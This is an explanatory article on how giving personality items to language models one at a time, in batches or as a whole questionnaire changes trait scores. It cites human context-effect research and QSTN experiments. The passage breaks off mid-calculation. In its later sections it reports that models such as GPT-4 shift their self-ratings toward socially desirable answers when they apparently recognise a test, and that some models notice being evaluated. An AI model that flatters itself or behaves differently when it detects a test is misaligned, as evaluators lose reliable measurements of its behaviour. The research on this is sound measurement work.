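# Giving language models personality items one at a time or as a whole questionnaire

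## In what ways can a questionnaire be given to a language model?

A personality questionnaire is a list of short statements, such as "I am the life of the party". Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, and psychologists combine the ratings into scores on a few broad traits. Psychologists wrote these questionnaires for people, but since the early 2020s researchers have also given them to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They want to see what kind of personality a model's answers describe.

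Wen, Yang and colleagues (2024) reviewed studies of personality in language models in *Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition* and found no consensus on the results, even for the same model. They attributed this to factors including differences in assessment approach, prompt settings and model version. One easily overlooked prompt setting is how much of the questionnaire the model sees at once. A person filling in a paper questionnaire can see the whole sheet and remembers the last few answers, but a language model has only the text that the researcher sends. The researcher may send one statement or the whole questionnaire, with or without the answers so far. That choice can change the scores, how much they vary between attempts, and how well the answers to statements about the same trait agree with each other.

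### Items, ratings and trait scores

An item is one statement in a questionnaire. Many studies of language models use items for the Big Five, the broad traits that dominate academic personality testing: openness (curiosity, interest in ideas and art), conscientiousness (order and diligence), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (warmth and cooperation) and neuroticism (proneness to worry and low mood). One Big Five questionnaire, the Big Five Inventory-2, has 60 items, while Serapio-García and colleagues adapted a personality inventory with 300, according to *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* from St John's College, Cambridge.

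Wen and colleagues reprint an item from the original Big Five Inventory: "I see myself as someone who is helpful and unselfish with others." The respondent picks a number from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), where 3 means neither agree nor disagree.

People can easily answer a questionnaire item with a number, but getting a language model to do so takes some engineering, because language models produce open-ended text and many chatbots decline questions about their own opinions and experiences. Researchers have told models to reply with only a number, rewritten the items in the third person, or added a persona prompt, which is text that tells the model whom to answer as. A small program then picks the number out of the reply. Some researchers compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers instead of using a reply.

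Scoring has one complication. Questionnaires usually contain some reverse-keyed items, for which agreement counts as a *low* score on the trait. On a five-point scale the scorer flips such a rating by subtracting it from 6, so that 1 becomes 5 and 2 becomes 4. The trait score is the mean of the ratings after this flip. Here is an invented example with four extraversion items:

| Item | Direction | Rating | Counts as |
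|---|---|---|---|
| I am the life of the party | normal | 4 | 4 |
| I start conversations | normal | 5 | 5 |
| I don't talk a lot | reverse-keyed | 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| I keep in the background | reverse-keyed | 3 | 6 − 3 = 3 |

The four values add up to 16, so the trait score is 16 / 4 = 4.0. A scorer who forgot the flip would get 14 / 4 = 3.5 and report that the respondent is noticeably less outgoing.

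Reverse-keyed items also guard against a respondent who agrees with everything. Suppose a model rates all four items 4. After the flip the values are 4, 4, 2 and 2, and the trait score is 3.0, the middle of the scale. This matters for language models because Song and colleagues, cited by Wen and colleagues, observed that models tend to give identical answers whatever the context. A middling trait score can therefore come from moderate answers or from mechanical ones, and a reader needs the individual ratings to distinguish them.

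Real scores are often far from the middle of the scale. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 averaged 4.69 on conscientiousness and 2.11 on neuroticism over 20 repeated measurements, compared with 3.55 and 3.04 in a human sample. Their extraversion scores were close, at 3.10 for GPT-5 and 3.18 for the humans. The standard deviations for extraversion measure different things, because GPT-5's 0.37 is the variation between repetitions with one model, while the human 0.90 is the variation between people.

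### What the model has in view

A language model answers from the text in its context window, which is the text it can take in at one time. Each request to the model is a separate call, and the model keeps nothing between calls. If a researcher asks about parties in one call and about worrying in the next, the second answer cannot reflect the first unless the second call includes the first question and its answer.

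Chatbots appear to remember a conversation because the software around the model resends the transcript with every new message. Some chat products also save notes about a user and insert them into later conversations. An experimenter using a chat website has to switch that feature off, while one who calls the model from a program controls every word in the context.

A model's answers can also vary by chance. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce a 4 one time and a 5 the next, so researchers repeat the questionnaire. Each complete pass through all the items is called a run.

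### Three forms, and the batches in between

*QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source toolkit of the same name, pronounced "question", for giving questionnaires to language models. Its three modes of presentation correspond to the three basic forms a researcher can choose from.

In isolated administration, which QSTN labels "single-item", the researcher asks each item in a fresh context that contains no other items or answers. A 60-item questionnaire takes 60 separate calls.

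In sequential administration, the model receives the items one at a time within a single conversation. It answers item 1, then receives item 2 with that first exchange still in its context, and so on. By the last item, the context contains all the earlier items and answers.

In whole-inventory administration, called "battery" mode in the QSTN toolkit, one prompt contains all the items and the model answers them in one response. In the toolkit's own experiment, that response was a structured list in which the model wrote a label for each question, followed directly by the rating for that question.

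Researchers can also split the questionnaire into batches, for instance six prompts of ten items each, although QSTN has no mode for this. The batch size is the number of items in one prompt. A batch size of 1 is isolated administration, and a batch size equal to the length of the questionnaire is whole-inventory administration.

A little notation makes the differences exact. Let c stand for the instruction, including any persona prompt, let q₁ to qₙ be the items in the order of presentation, and let a₁ to aₙ be the answers. The expression P(x | y) means the probability of x given y. Each form then defines a different probability for the answer to item i:

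| Form | Probability of answer i | Calls for n items |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated | P(aᵢ \| c, qᵢ) | n |
| Sequential | P(aᵢ \| c, q₁ … qᵢ, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁) | n |
| Whole-inventory | P(aᵢ \| c, q₁ … qₙ, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁) | 1 |

The earlier answers appear in the bottom row because a model given all sixty items in a single prompt still writes its ratings one at a time, and each rating becomes part of the context for the next.

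In isolated administration, the order of the items cannot matter because each call contains only one. The probability of a complete set of answers is the product of the separate probabilities, P(a₁ | c, q₁) × … × P(aₙ | c, qₙ). The other two forms in the table allow carryover, a change in the answer to one item caused by other items or answers in the context.

For item 1, the isolated and sequential forms both reduce to P(a₁ | c, q₁), so any difference between them on that item must come from sampling noise or incidental differences in formatting. Only whole-inventory administration lets the first answer depend on later items. If item 1 is about parties and item 40 is about worrying, the model already has the item about worrying in its context when it writes its first rating. It also has ample evidence that the text is a personality test, which a single statement about parties might not provide.

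By the last item, a sequential run and a whole-inventory run both contain every item and all the earlier answers. They differ only in layout, since the sequential run is a back-and-forth conversation and the whole-inventory run is a list of statements followed by a list of ratings. Averages over a whole questionnaire hide how the difference between forms changes from item to item, so a researcher who wants to know where two forms diverge should compare the answers at each position.

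When a model receives a questionnaire in batches of, say, ten items, its first answer in each batch can depend on the nine items below it, but no information carries over from one batch to the next.

Some models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In the isolated form, this reasoning can deal only with the current item. In the whole-inventory form, a model may reason about several items before it gives its first rating, and that reasoning is then added to the conditions on the right-hand side of the formula. A later item can therefore directly influence an earlier answer.

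### What each form costs

Providers commonly charge by the token, and long prompts take longer to process. As an example, a questionnaire might have 60 items of 40 tokens each and an instruction of 100 tokens. This example leaves out the answers and any caching (reusing computation for text that several calls share).

Isolated administration sends the instruction and one item 60 times, which makes 60 × (100 + 40) = 8,400 input tokens. Whole-inventory administration sends everything once: 100 + 60 × 40 = 2,500 tokens. Sequential administration is far more expensive, because each call repeats all the items so far. Call number i carries 100 + 40 × i tokens, so the total is

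60 × 100 + 40 × (1 + 2 + … + 60) = 6,000 + 40 × 1,830 = 79,200 tokens.

The final sequential call alone contains 2,500 tokens, as many as the whole-inventory run. Six batches of ten items would use 6 × 500 = 3,000 tokens.

The gap widens with the length of the questionnaire, since the sequential total grows roughly with the square of the number of items. On the same assumptions, a 300-item questionnaire takes 42,000 tokens isolated, 12,100 whole-inventory and 1,836,000 sequential. Lengthening the persona prompt by 1,000 tokens adds 1,000 tokens to a whole-inventory run of the 60-item questionnaire and 60,000 to an isolated or sequential run.

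Kreutner and colleagues compared the token use and running time of the three forms, using 16 questions and the model Llama-3.3-70B. One simulated respondent took 723 input tokens in whole-inventory form, 4,288 in isolated form and 8,216 in sequential form. The full experiment, with 7,530 simulated respondents and three repetitions, ran for about 1 hour 35 minutes, 3 hours 22 minutes and 9 hours 29 minutes respectively on two high-end graphics processors. Sequential administration took about six times as long as whole-inventory administration, even though QSTN automatically caches shared text when it runs a model locally. It is slow partly because each call must wait for the previous one, whereas a researcher can send isolated calls all at once.

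### How the forms compared in QSTN's own experiment

The three forms produced different answers, so cost alone can't settle which to use. Kreutner and colleagues took 16 questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, in which people rate their feelings towards groups such as Democrats, Muslims or Christians from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). For each of 7,530 real respondents, they wrote a persona prompt with the person's age, race, gender, education, income and politics, and asked the model to answer as that person. They tested ten open-weight models released in 2024 and 2025 on all three forms, three times each, and collected 10,843,200 answers.

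Kreutner and colleagues compared these answers with the real ones using two measures, both of which are lower when the match is closer. The mean absolute error is the average distance between the model's rating and the rating of the individual it was imitating. The Wasserstein distance is how far the model's ratings would have to shift, on average, to turn their distribution into the human one. They computed the Wasserstein distance within subgroups defined by gender, race and ideology.

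For individuals the form made little practical difference. With Llama-3.3-70B the mean absolute error was 17.87 points isolated, 18.23 sequential and 17.67 whole-inventory. The distributions moved more, as the Wasserstein distances for seven of the ten models show:

| Model | Isolated | Sequential | Whole-inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.73 | 14.18 | 13.56 |
| Qwen3-30B | 15.21 | 13.88 | 13.68 |
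| Gemma-3-27B | 15.17 | 14.00 | 14.26 |
| Qwen3-4B | 15.18 | 13.75 | 15.59 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 16.39 | 16.48 | 17.62 |
| Phi-4-mini | 14.56 | 11.69 | 12.21 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.52 | 18.66 | 18.15 |

Eight of the ten models came closer to the human distributions when given the whole inventory than when given each item in isolation, and nine did so when given the items in sequence. For Llama-3.3-70B, moving from isolated items to the whole inventory improved the match by about 8 per cent. Results for the smaller models were inconsistent. Llama-3.2-1B improved greatly with shared context, though its results on isolated items had been very poor, while Gemma-3-4B did best with isolated items.

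When Llama-3.3-70B was asked in isolation how its assigned respondents felt about gays and lesbians, the distribution of its ratings fitted the human one poorly. With earlier questions and answers in the context, its ratings shifted towards the neutral middle of the scale, where many real respondents had placed theirs. Carryover from the earlier items therefore improved the fit in this case. This matches the overall pattern, in which shared context gave the groups a more realistic spread of answers but did not make the model much better at guessing what a particular person had said.

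Kreutner and colleagues also analysed the questions separately, using the first one as their baseline because no other answers are in the context at that point, whichever form is used. But in the whole-inventory form, the other fifteen questions are already in the context, so the first question is not a context-free baseline in that form.

Based on these results and the savings, Kreutner and colleagues recommend giving the whole inventory at once by default in work with long persona prompts, provided that researchers test this on their own model and task. The advice is sensible for simulated surveys but less well supported for personality testing. The experiment used ratings of political groups, with no traits to score and no reverse-keyed items. More importantly, each persona was based on a real person whose recorded ratings could be compared with the model's answers. A researcher who gives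 the Big Five Inventory to a model without a persona has no such person to check against. The experiment does show that the format can change the distribution of a model's answers when the questions and personas stay the same, and that the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the model.

### Which forms researchers use

Many accounts of personality tests on language models leave out how the items were presented. In their section on questionnaires, Wen and colleagues sort studies by how the researchers phrased the task and extracted the rating. They note, for example, that Jiang and colleagues, who built the Machine Personality Inventory, pulled the chosen option out of the reply by matching text patterns. They also note that Huang and colleagues, whose PsychoBench is a collection of psychological scales for language models, told the model to reply only with a number on the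 scale. The section does not distinguish studies that presented items one at a time from those that presented them together.

The AI Psychometrics Lab, a self-published web project, explicitly uses isolated administration. It gives each item in a fresh context window and repeats it over several samples, a procedure it calls the Stateless Independent Context Window Approach. Heston and Gillette (2025), in *Large Language Models Demonstrate Distinct Personality Profiles*, tested four models of April 2024 and administered all tests "in a new chat". A new chat keeps out whatever came before the test, but it can hold one item, sixty items in turn, or a whole questionnaire pasted in at once, so the phrase alone doesn't show how the items were given.

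Researchers still test chatbots this way, as two studies from autumn 2026 show. Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026) reports that Sophie Körner and colleagues at the University of Mainz gave standard questionnaires to 70 people and seven models. The models described themselves as more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic than the people did. When the test was repeated a day later, the Big Five results correlated at 0.88 with the first set, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *هل يمتلك الذكاء الاصطناعي شخصية؟*. Researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China gave the 60-item Big Five Inventory-2 to five chatbots in English and Mandarin, with 30 runs per language. Digital Trends describes the resulting profiles as generally stable and favourable. Neither study tested the newest systems; the models included ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o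 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Study | Test | Form of administration |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, Machine Personality Inventory | Big Five items | Not covered in Wen and colleagues' account |
| Huang and colleagues, PsychoBench | Collection of psychological scales | Not covered in Wen and colleagues' account |
| Heston and Gillette | Big Five and a Jungian type test | "In a new chat" |
| AI Psychometrics Lab | Big Five and two other inventories | Isolated |
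| Kreutner and colleagues | 16 ratings of political groups | All three, compared |
| Körner and colleagues | Big Five, self-esteem, narcissism | Not stated in the press reports by Nautilus and Asharq Al-Awsat |
| University of Science and Technology of China | Big Five Inventory-2 | Not stated in the press report by Digital Trends |

The gaps in the right-hand column limit what a reader can conclude from the main findings. Suppose a chatbot produces nearly the same profile in 30 runs. If it received each item in a fresh context, each rating was stable without the other items or answers present. If all 60 items were in one prompt, the ratings within a run could have influenced one another, so the consistent profile is weaker evidence about any single item.

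Small differences are even harder to interpret. Digital Trends reports that ChatGPT-4o scored 4.74 on open-mindedness in English and 4.81 in Mandarin, a gap of 0.07 on a five-point scale. If another team gave the questionnaire in a different way and didn't find the gap, they wouldn't know whether the language effect was unreliable or the change in method had hidden it.

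## What do earlier questions do to people's answers?

Survey researchers studied carryover in people decades before anyone gave a questionnaire to a language model. In one American survey, about half the respondents said that the United States should let Communist newspaper reporters work in the country. When the same question followed one about letting American reporters work in a Communist country, nearly three quarters said yes. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988) recount this case in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*. The usual explanation, they report, is that people answered from their feelings about communism unless the question about American reporters had made them think of fairness.

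Effects this large come mostly from political opinion surveys. Personality items have produced smaller and less consistent effects, but even a small effect can undermine an assumption used to score personality tests.

### Local independence

The assumption is called local independence. It means that among people with the same level of a trait, the answer to one item is unrelated to the answer to any other. If θ (theta) stands for the trait level and x₁ and x₂ for the answers to two items, then

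P(x₁, x₂ | θ) = P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₂ | θ).

In the whole population, answers to extraversion items correlate because outgoing people agree with most of them. Under local independence, the trait accounts for all of that correlation, so among equally outgoing people, someone's answer about parties doesn't help predict their answer about starting conversations.

Carryover breaks this. Take an invented group of 100 equally outgoing people, each with a 60 per cent chance of agreeing with either of two items. Now suppose that a quarter of them don't consider the second item at all and simply repeat their first answer:

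| Answers | No carryover | A quarter repeat their first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with both items | 36 | 42 |
| Agree with only one | 48 | 36 |
| Agree with neither | 16 | 22 |

In both columns 60 people agree with each item, so the average score is the same. But with carryover, the two answers correlate at 0.25 even though these people don't differ in extraversion. A researcher who compares only averages will miss the carryover, and one who checks how strongly the items correlate may attribute the correlation to extraversion when it came from repetition.

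The assumption is also part of the reason for asking so many questions. Any single rating contains random error, and as *Optimizing Brief Assessments in Research on the Psychology of Aging* explains, the errors of different items cancel out when researchers combine them. If ten ratings have independent errors of equal variance, their average has a tenth of the error variance of one rating. If each pair of errors correlates at ρ, the fraction for k items is [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k. For ten items and ρ = 0.25, this gives 3.25 / 10 = 0.325, so averaging the ten ratings reduces error only about as much as averaging three with independent errors. The correlated errors also make the ratings agree more closely than independent errors would, so the test looks more precise than it is.

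Similar wording also breaks local independence, even without carryover, because two items with nearly the same wording share something beyond the trait. If a researcher varies the persona prompt, a language model's ratings of two near-synonyms will rise and fall together even when the model is given each item alone.

### How one question can change the answer to another

Tourangeau and Rasinski divide answering into four steps. A respondent interprets the question, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings, forms a judgement from them, and picks one of the available responses. Earlier questions can interfere at every step, shifting the answer either towards the earlier material, which Tourangeau and Rasinski call "carryover", or away from it, which they call "backfire". In a broader sense, "carryover" means any change caused by other items or answers, which includes both.

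People can use an earlier question to work out what a later one means. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure bill before the US Congress. When a block of questions about inflation came directly before the question about the bill, 27.5 per cent favoured it, compared with 12.5 per cent after neutral questions. The share answering "don't know" fell from 62.5 to 55 per cent. People had apparently concluded that the bill was meant to reduce inflation. When the same inflation questions were scattered through the questionnaire, 8.8 per cent favoured the bill. In a replication with a different unfamiliar issue, the block had no effect when the wording made the issue clear.

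Personality items can be vague in the same way. *Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research* (Podsakoff, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2003), a review of how measurement methods distort results, describes a "chameleon effect" that Marsh and Yeung found in 1999. Answers to general self-esteem items such as "I feel good about myself" shifted to reflect the items around them. Among questions about schoolwork, for example, a respondent could easily take the statement to be about schoolwork.

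Earlier questions can also bring particular beliefs to mind. In a study by Tourangeau and Rasinski, people who had answered four items on women's rights supported legal abortion more than people who had answered four on traditional values, and a group given neutral items fell in between. The researchers scattered these items among unrelated ones. They expected the effect mainly in people who hold beliefs on both sides, because their answers can depend on which beliefs come to mind first.

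At the judgement step, people can use earlier material as a standard of comparison. Strack, Schwarz and Gschneidinger asked people to recall good or bad events from their past and then rate their present happiness. Those who recalled good events rated themselves less happy than those who recalled bad ones, presumably because the present looked dull beside the good memories. Psychologists call this contrast. The opposite is assimilation, in which the answer moves towards the earlier material. When people in a follow-up recalled the events vividly and in detail, the effect reversed to assimilation, apparently because the memories now changed their mood.

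Finally, respondents may adjust an answer before giving it. Podsakoff and colleagues describe a "consistency motif", a desire to appear consistent and rational that leads people to look for similarities between questions. Someone who has just said that they love parties may hesitate to agree that they keep in the background. Tourangeau and Rasinski expect this pressure to be strongest when the items are closely and obviously related and the respondent cares about the subject. A less involved person may instead balance a run of one-sided answers with a different one, to avoid looking extreme.

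In all these cases the respondent might already have held a settled opinion, but people often have none. Tourangeau and Rasinski point out that people always have to generate a response on the spot, and that those who know little about an issue may build an opinion from cues in the situation. Once a person answering one item has concluded that they are "quite organised", that conclusion is the easiest thing to use for the next. Harrison and McLaughlin, whom Podsakoff and colleagues quote, describe carryover as earlier items leaving an easily accessible set of thoughts that the respondent then uses to answer later ones. They also found that people rated neutral items much like the positive or negative items around them.

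These mechanisms should affect reverse-keyed items differently. Suppose someone rates "I am the life of the party" 5 and then reads "I keep in the background". If they try to be consistent, they will answer 1, which is reverse-scored as 5, so the two items agree perfectly. If they mechanically repeat their first rating, the second 5 is scored as 1 and the items disagree. Podsakoff and colleagues cite evidence that respondents who have settled into a pattern of answering may stop noticing how items are worded. Even if only 10 per cent of respondents overlook the reversal, the reverse-keyed items can appear in statistical analysis to measure a separate trait. Carryover can therefore make a trait's items agree more or less than they otherwise would.

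### Evidence from personality questionnaires

Earlier questions can easily shift people's attitudes towards an obscure bill. Their self-descriptions ought to be steadier, since they have known themselves all their lives. But in 2001, Steinberg wrote in *The consequences of pairing questions* that researchers had still done little work on context effects in the measurement of psychological constructs.

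The best-known claim comes from a 1988 article by Knowles, subtitled "Measuring changes the measure", one of several studies covered by the short note *Does Item Order or Context Matter?*. Knowles found that items near the end of a questionnaire related more strongly to the total score than items near the beginning. People may form a clearer view of themselves as they answer, in which case later items would measure that view more reliably, though the test might have partly created it.

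To test how general the finding was, Steinberg (1994) used item response theory, a family of statistical models in which the probability of each answer depends on the respondent's trait level. The analysis suggested that narrower effects involving particular items could explain the earlier results. If answering gradually sharpens people's view of themselves, moving almost any item towards the end should improve it. If the effects are specific to particular items, an item's position matters only because it changes which items come before it.

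Later work with randomised order gives Knowles some support. In *Is reliability compromised towards the end of long personality inventories?*, 2,352 volunteers rated themselves on about 500 items, each person in a different random order. The study tested whether tired respondents become careless. People did answer faster towards the end, but their ratings in the second half were, if anything, more reliable than those in the first. Better items at the end can't explain the difference, because every item came early for some people and late for others. The study doesn't show whether people had come to know themselves better, had got used to the rating scale, or were keeping their answers consistent.

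If each answer influences the next, two items should correlate more when they are close together. *Proximity of Items Does Not Necessarily Affect Their Correlation* reports two tests of this, in samples of 742 and 205 people, mostly undergraduates. The authors expected a strong effect that faded quickly with distance, but found no evidence of one. They concluded that item proximity need not be a major concern for researchers using common inventories in randomised order. The larger sample should have been large enough to reveal a strong effect, though the smaller one could easily have missed a weak effect.

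*The Item Context Effect*, a preprint, reports the largest direct test, with four experiments and 4,895 participants. The experiments used a ten-item Big Five questionnaire and an 18-item one for the HEXACO model, which adds honesty-humility as a sixth trait. Before the target items, different groups answered items keyed in the same direction, items keyed in the opposite direction, or unrelated filler items, while a control group went straight to the target items. Ratings and the correlations within each scale barely varied between the groups, and the authors advise researchers not to worry too much about item order.

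Measurement invariance did not hold across the groups in these experiments, which fits less well with that advice. Invariance means that the items relate to the trait in the same way in every group, so people with equal trait levels can be expected to score equally. Without it, two groups can have similar averages even though their scores don't mean quite the same thing. The experiments are therefore good evidence against large shifts in people's self-ratings, but weaker evidence that context makes no difference at all.

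Haas (2004) also found no significant context effects on conscientiousness items in a Big Five inventory (*Individual differences influencing context effects in responding to items assessing conscientiousness*). Only one of the personal characteristics that might have made some people more susceptible predicted the effect, and it accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation.

### Grouping the items of a trait

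A researcher can print all the extraversion items together or scatter them among the others. Grouping makes it obvious what the items have in common, and scattering is a standard way to hide what a test measures from job applicants who might fake their answers. If people try to be consistent, their answers should agree more closely when the items are grouped.

Some studies find that results differ between grouped and randomly ordered items. *Some Unfortunate Consequences of Non-Randomized, Grouped-Item Survey Administration in IS Research* compared grouped items with a new random order for each respondent, using measures from information-systems research. The reliability of the scales differed significantly between the two formats, and the grouped format also showed widespread anomalies related to item order. Critics of grouping in that field argue that it hides a scale's true reliability.

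Hunt (2005) judged in *An Examination of the Effects of Item Grouping on Internal Consistency* that the few existing studies had not established what grouping items does in tests that measure several traits at once. Podsakoff and colleagues explain why the effect of mixing items is hard to predict. When items from similar scales alternate, respondents find it harder to tell the scales apart, which raises the correlations between them. Respondents also find it harder to see what the items of one scale share, which makes that scale less reliable and lowers the same correlations. In *The Effects of Re-Framing and Respondent Personality on Psychometric Outcomes*, Babcock (2018) had 300 people answer 16 personality scales and found that neighbouring items correlated less when the second required respondents to switch to a different context.

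In *Considering construct strength and personality differences on susceptibility to context effects*, Pawirosetiko (2022) concluded that randomising the items did not change how respondents interpreted them. Random order still inflated scores, and grouping lowered them. This matters most for people near a clinical threshold, where a small shift can change a diagnosis. It also matters when comparing a language model's score with a human average, which depends on absolute scores.

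### Human norms come from whole questionnaires

To say that a model is unusually conscientious, a researcher needs a norm, meaning the distribution of scores in a large sample of people. Those people answered the whole questionnaire, usually in one sitting, so any effect of earlier questions on later answers is already included in the norm's average scores and the correlations between items.

Telling people to forget the previous item doesn't remove its influence on their next answer. Scattering the items, adding filler questions or waiting a week weakens the connection between two answers, but people still remember taking the test. A language model given each item in isolation therefore answers under conditions that no one in the human sample experienced.

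Randomising the order of items is a partial substitute for asking people each item alone. If 6,000 people each receive 60 items in a random order, each item comes first for about 100 of them, and no earlier item can affect those answers. Researchers could compare the average first answer to each item with a model's isolated answers, but they couldn't calculate correlations between items, because each person gives only one first answer.

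The human experiments suggest that earlier items rarely shift people's average self-ratings by much, so a large gap between the human average and the score of a model that saw each item alone is unlikely to come from the effect of earlier items on people. Comparing how well the items agree with each other is riskier, because people's answers may have become more consistent during the test.

None of this shows how strongly a language model will respond to its own earlier answers. People's earlier answers fade from short-term memory, and Podsakoff and colleagues note that carryover is more likely on short scales because less has faded. When a model answers items in sequence, its earlier answers stay in its context word for word. A model also has no lifelong experience of its own behaviour to compare with those answers, so the steadiness of people's self-descriptions is a poor guide to how steady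 a model's will be.

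## Do trait scores change when more items share a prompt?

*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on batch size in personality testing. GPT-4's scores moved by more than a human standard deviation when it received 20 items in a prompt instead of one. Its extraversion, openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness rose, and its neuroticism fell. The other seven models shifted in the same flattering direction, mostly by less. In people, changing the items that come before a personality item rarely moves average self-ratings by much.

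Salecha and colleagues call this social desirability bias, a shift in answers towards what people generally approve of. They think that a model given several items in one prompt recognises a personality test and then gives answers that look good. The shift is well documented for the models they tested, but their explanation is less certain.

### The batch-size experiment

Salecha and colleagues used a 100-item Big Five questionnaire from the International Personality Item Pool, a public collection of items. They split it into batches of 1 to 20 items and started a new session for each batch. They gave the models instructions similar to those for human participants, and also asked for exactly one number per item. Each model completed 30 trials.

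The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and all are now old. The article dates the runs between August and December 2023, which can't be right for every model, because the Claude 3 versions it lists are dated 29 February 2024.

GPT-4's conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20 when each prompt contained 20 items instead of one, and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Across the five traits, the average shift was 0.82 points on the five-point scale, or 1.20 human standard deviations. A shift of that size would move a person from average to about the 88th percentile.

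This change is large enough to reverse a comparison with people. The human sample in the GPT-5 study of cooperative behaviour averaged 3.55 on conscientiousness. By that rough standard, GPT-4 scores below the human average when given single items and well above it when given 20 at a time.

To compare models, Salecha and colleagues used batches of 10:

| Model | Average shift from 1 to 10 items | In human standard deviations |
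|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The researchers conclude that trait scores shift more in larger and more recent models. This holds within each model family, most clearly between Llama 2 and Llama 3, but not between companies. Claude 3 Opus is newer than GPT-4, but its scores shifted much less. Eight models from four companies are too few to predict whether later models will follow the trend.

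Most of the shift in GPT-4's scores had appeared by 10 items per prompt. Going from 10 to 20 added only about 0.11 points, so halving a batch of 20 is unlikely to halve the effect.

### Evidence that models recognise the test

The explanation requires a model to infer that the items come from a personality test, identify which answers people approve of, and shift its ratings toward those answers.

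Salecha and colleagues tested the first step by showing models a few randomly chosen items and asking them to identify the source. With five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for PaLM 2 and 45 per cent for GPT-3.5. The researchers suggest that scores also shift more in models that recognise the test better, but the two are only loosely related. If the Claude 3 figure covers Haiku, Haiku recognised the test about twice as often as GPT-3.5, yet its scores shifted less.

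Newer models rate the desirability of traits much as people do. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate the desirability of 100 adjectives describing people. Each model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with human ratings of the same words.

The best evidence for test recognition comes from Salecha and colleagues, who told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five personality survey and then gave it a single item. Its scores moved about as far as they did when it received five items without being told this. The context contained no other items or answers, so knowing what the test was must have been enough to shift the scores.

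It is less clear that GPT-4 uses this knowledge when nobody tells it that it is being tested, since a model may identify a questionnaire when asked and still not take this into account while rating the items. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that the ability to recognise a test and the ability to act on that recognition vary independently. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. Neither finding concerns personality ratings, but both are reasons not to treat accurate identification as proof of the whole explanation.

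Models may also become more likely to recognise that they are being tested as items arrive one by one in a single conversation. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) reports that AI characters given a series of test prompts remarked more and more on being evaluated as the conversation went on. One character, which the researchers had written to be sceptical, called the session a "lightning round". Each character answered each item only once, and the researchers describe these observations as illustrative.

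Salecha and colleagues also checked whether the models were repeating answers they had seen alongside these exact items in their training data. They paraphrased the items by hand and found a similar shift. The models are therefore unlikely to have relied on the exact wording, though they could still have recognised the paraphrased items as a Big Five questionnaire.

In *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), an interview published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Johannes Eichstaedt, one of the researchers, pointed to training on human feedback as a possible source of such behaviour, while Salecha suspected the choice of training data. The experiment didn't test either idea.

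### Could early answers pull the later ones along?

When a model rates items in a batch, it gives every rating after the first with its earlier ones in context. Those earlier answers can pull later ones into agreement with them, an effect called consistency pressure. GPT-4's single-item scores already leaned slightly in the desirable direction, with conscientiousness above 3 and neuroticism below 3. If the first few ratings in a batch happened to describe an orderly, calm respondent, later ratings might have matched them, whether or not GPT-4 had recognised a test.

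GPT-4's scores shifted when the prompt named the test and contained only one item, even though there were no earlier answers to agree with. Pressure to be consistent with earlier answers therefore isn't needed to explain a shift as large as the one from five items, though it may have contributed in larger batches. GPT-4 could already identify the test from five items more than 90 per cent of the time, yet its scores moved a little further between 10 items and 20. The additional earlier answers could have caused this, but so could stronger cues about the test or chance differences between trials.

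Salecha and colleagues tried three item orders: the original sequence, a full shuffle, and a shuffle within each trait. The shift in trait scores barely changed. If GPT-4 mainly kept its answers consistent within a trait, placing that trait's items side by side should have made the shift larger, so the result is some evidence against that explanation. It does little to test whether GPT-4 was answering as a generally admirable person would, because that tendency would affect scores across traits in any order.

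The first rating in each batch would be a much better test, because the model has read all 20 items but hasn't answered any. That rating should already be more desirable than the same item's rating in isolation if recognition causes the shift, and should match it if consistency pressure does. Thirty runs in batches of 20 contain 150 first ratings, which should be plenty to detect a shift of 0.8 points. Salecha and colleagues have put the full conversations online, so other researchers can make this comparison without running the models again.

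### Could single items get more answers in the middle?

GPT-4's single-item scores of 3.25 and 2.87 are both close to 3, the neutral answer. A chatbot that tends to avoid describing itself could give that answer to a single statement about parties. Twenty statements together are plainly a questionnaire, so the model may be more likely to use the whole scale. If its definite answers are flattering in both formats, giving more of them would make its scores look more desirable.

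If GPT-4 mostly answered 3 to single items, we learn little from those scores about how it describes itself, and the batched scores may be more informative. The term "bias" could then mislead researchers, because it implies that the single-item scores are the undistorted ones.

A short calculation shows what this explanation requires. Suppose that GPT-4's answers to conscientiousness items average 4.20 whenever it is willing to commit itself, as they did in batches of 20, and that with single items it falls back on a 3 a fraction m of the time. Its single-item average is then

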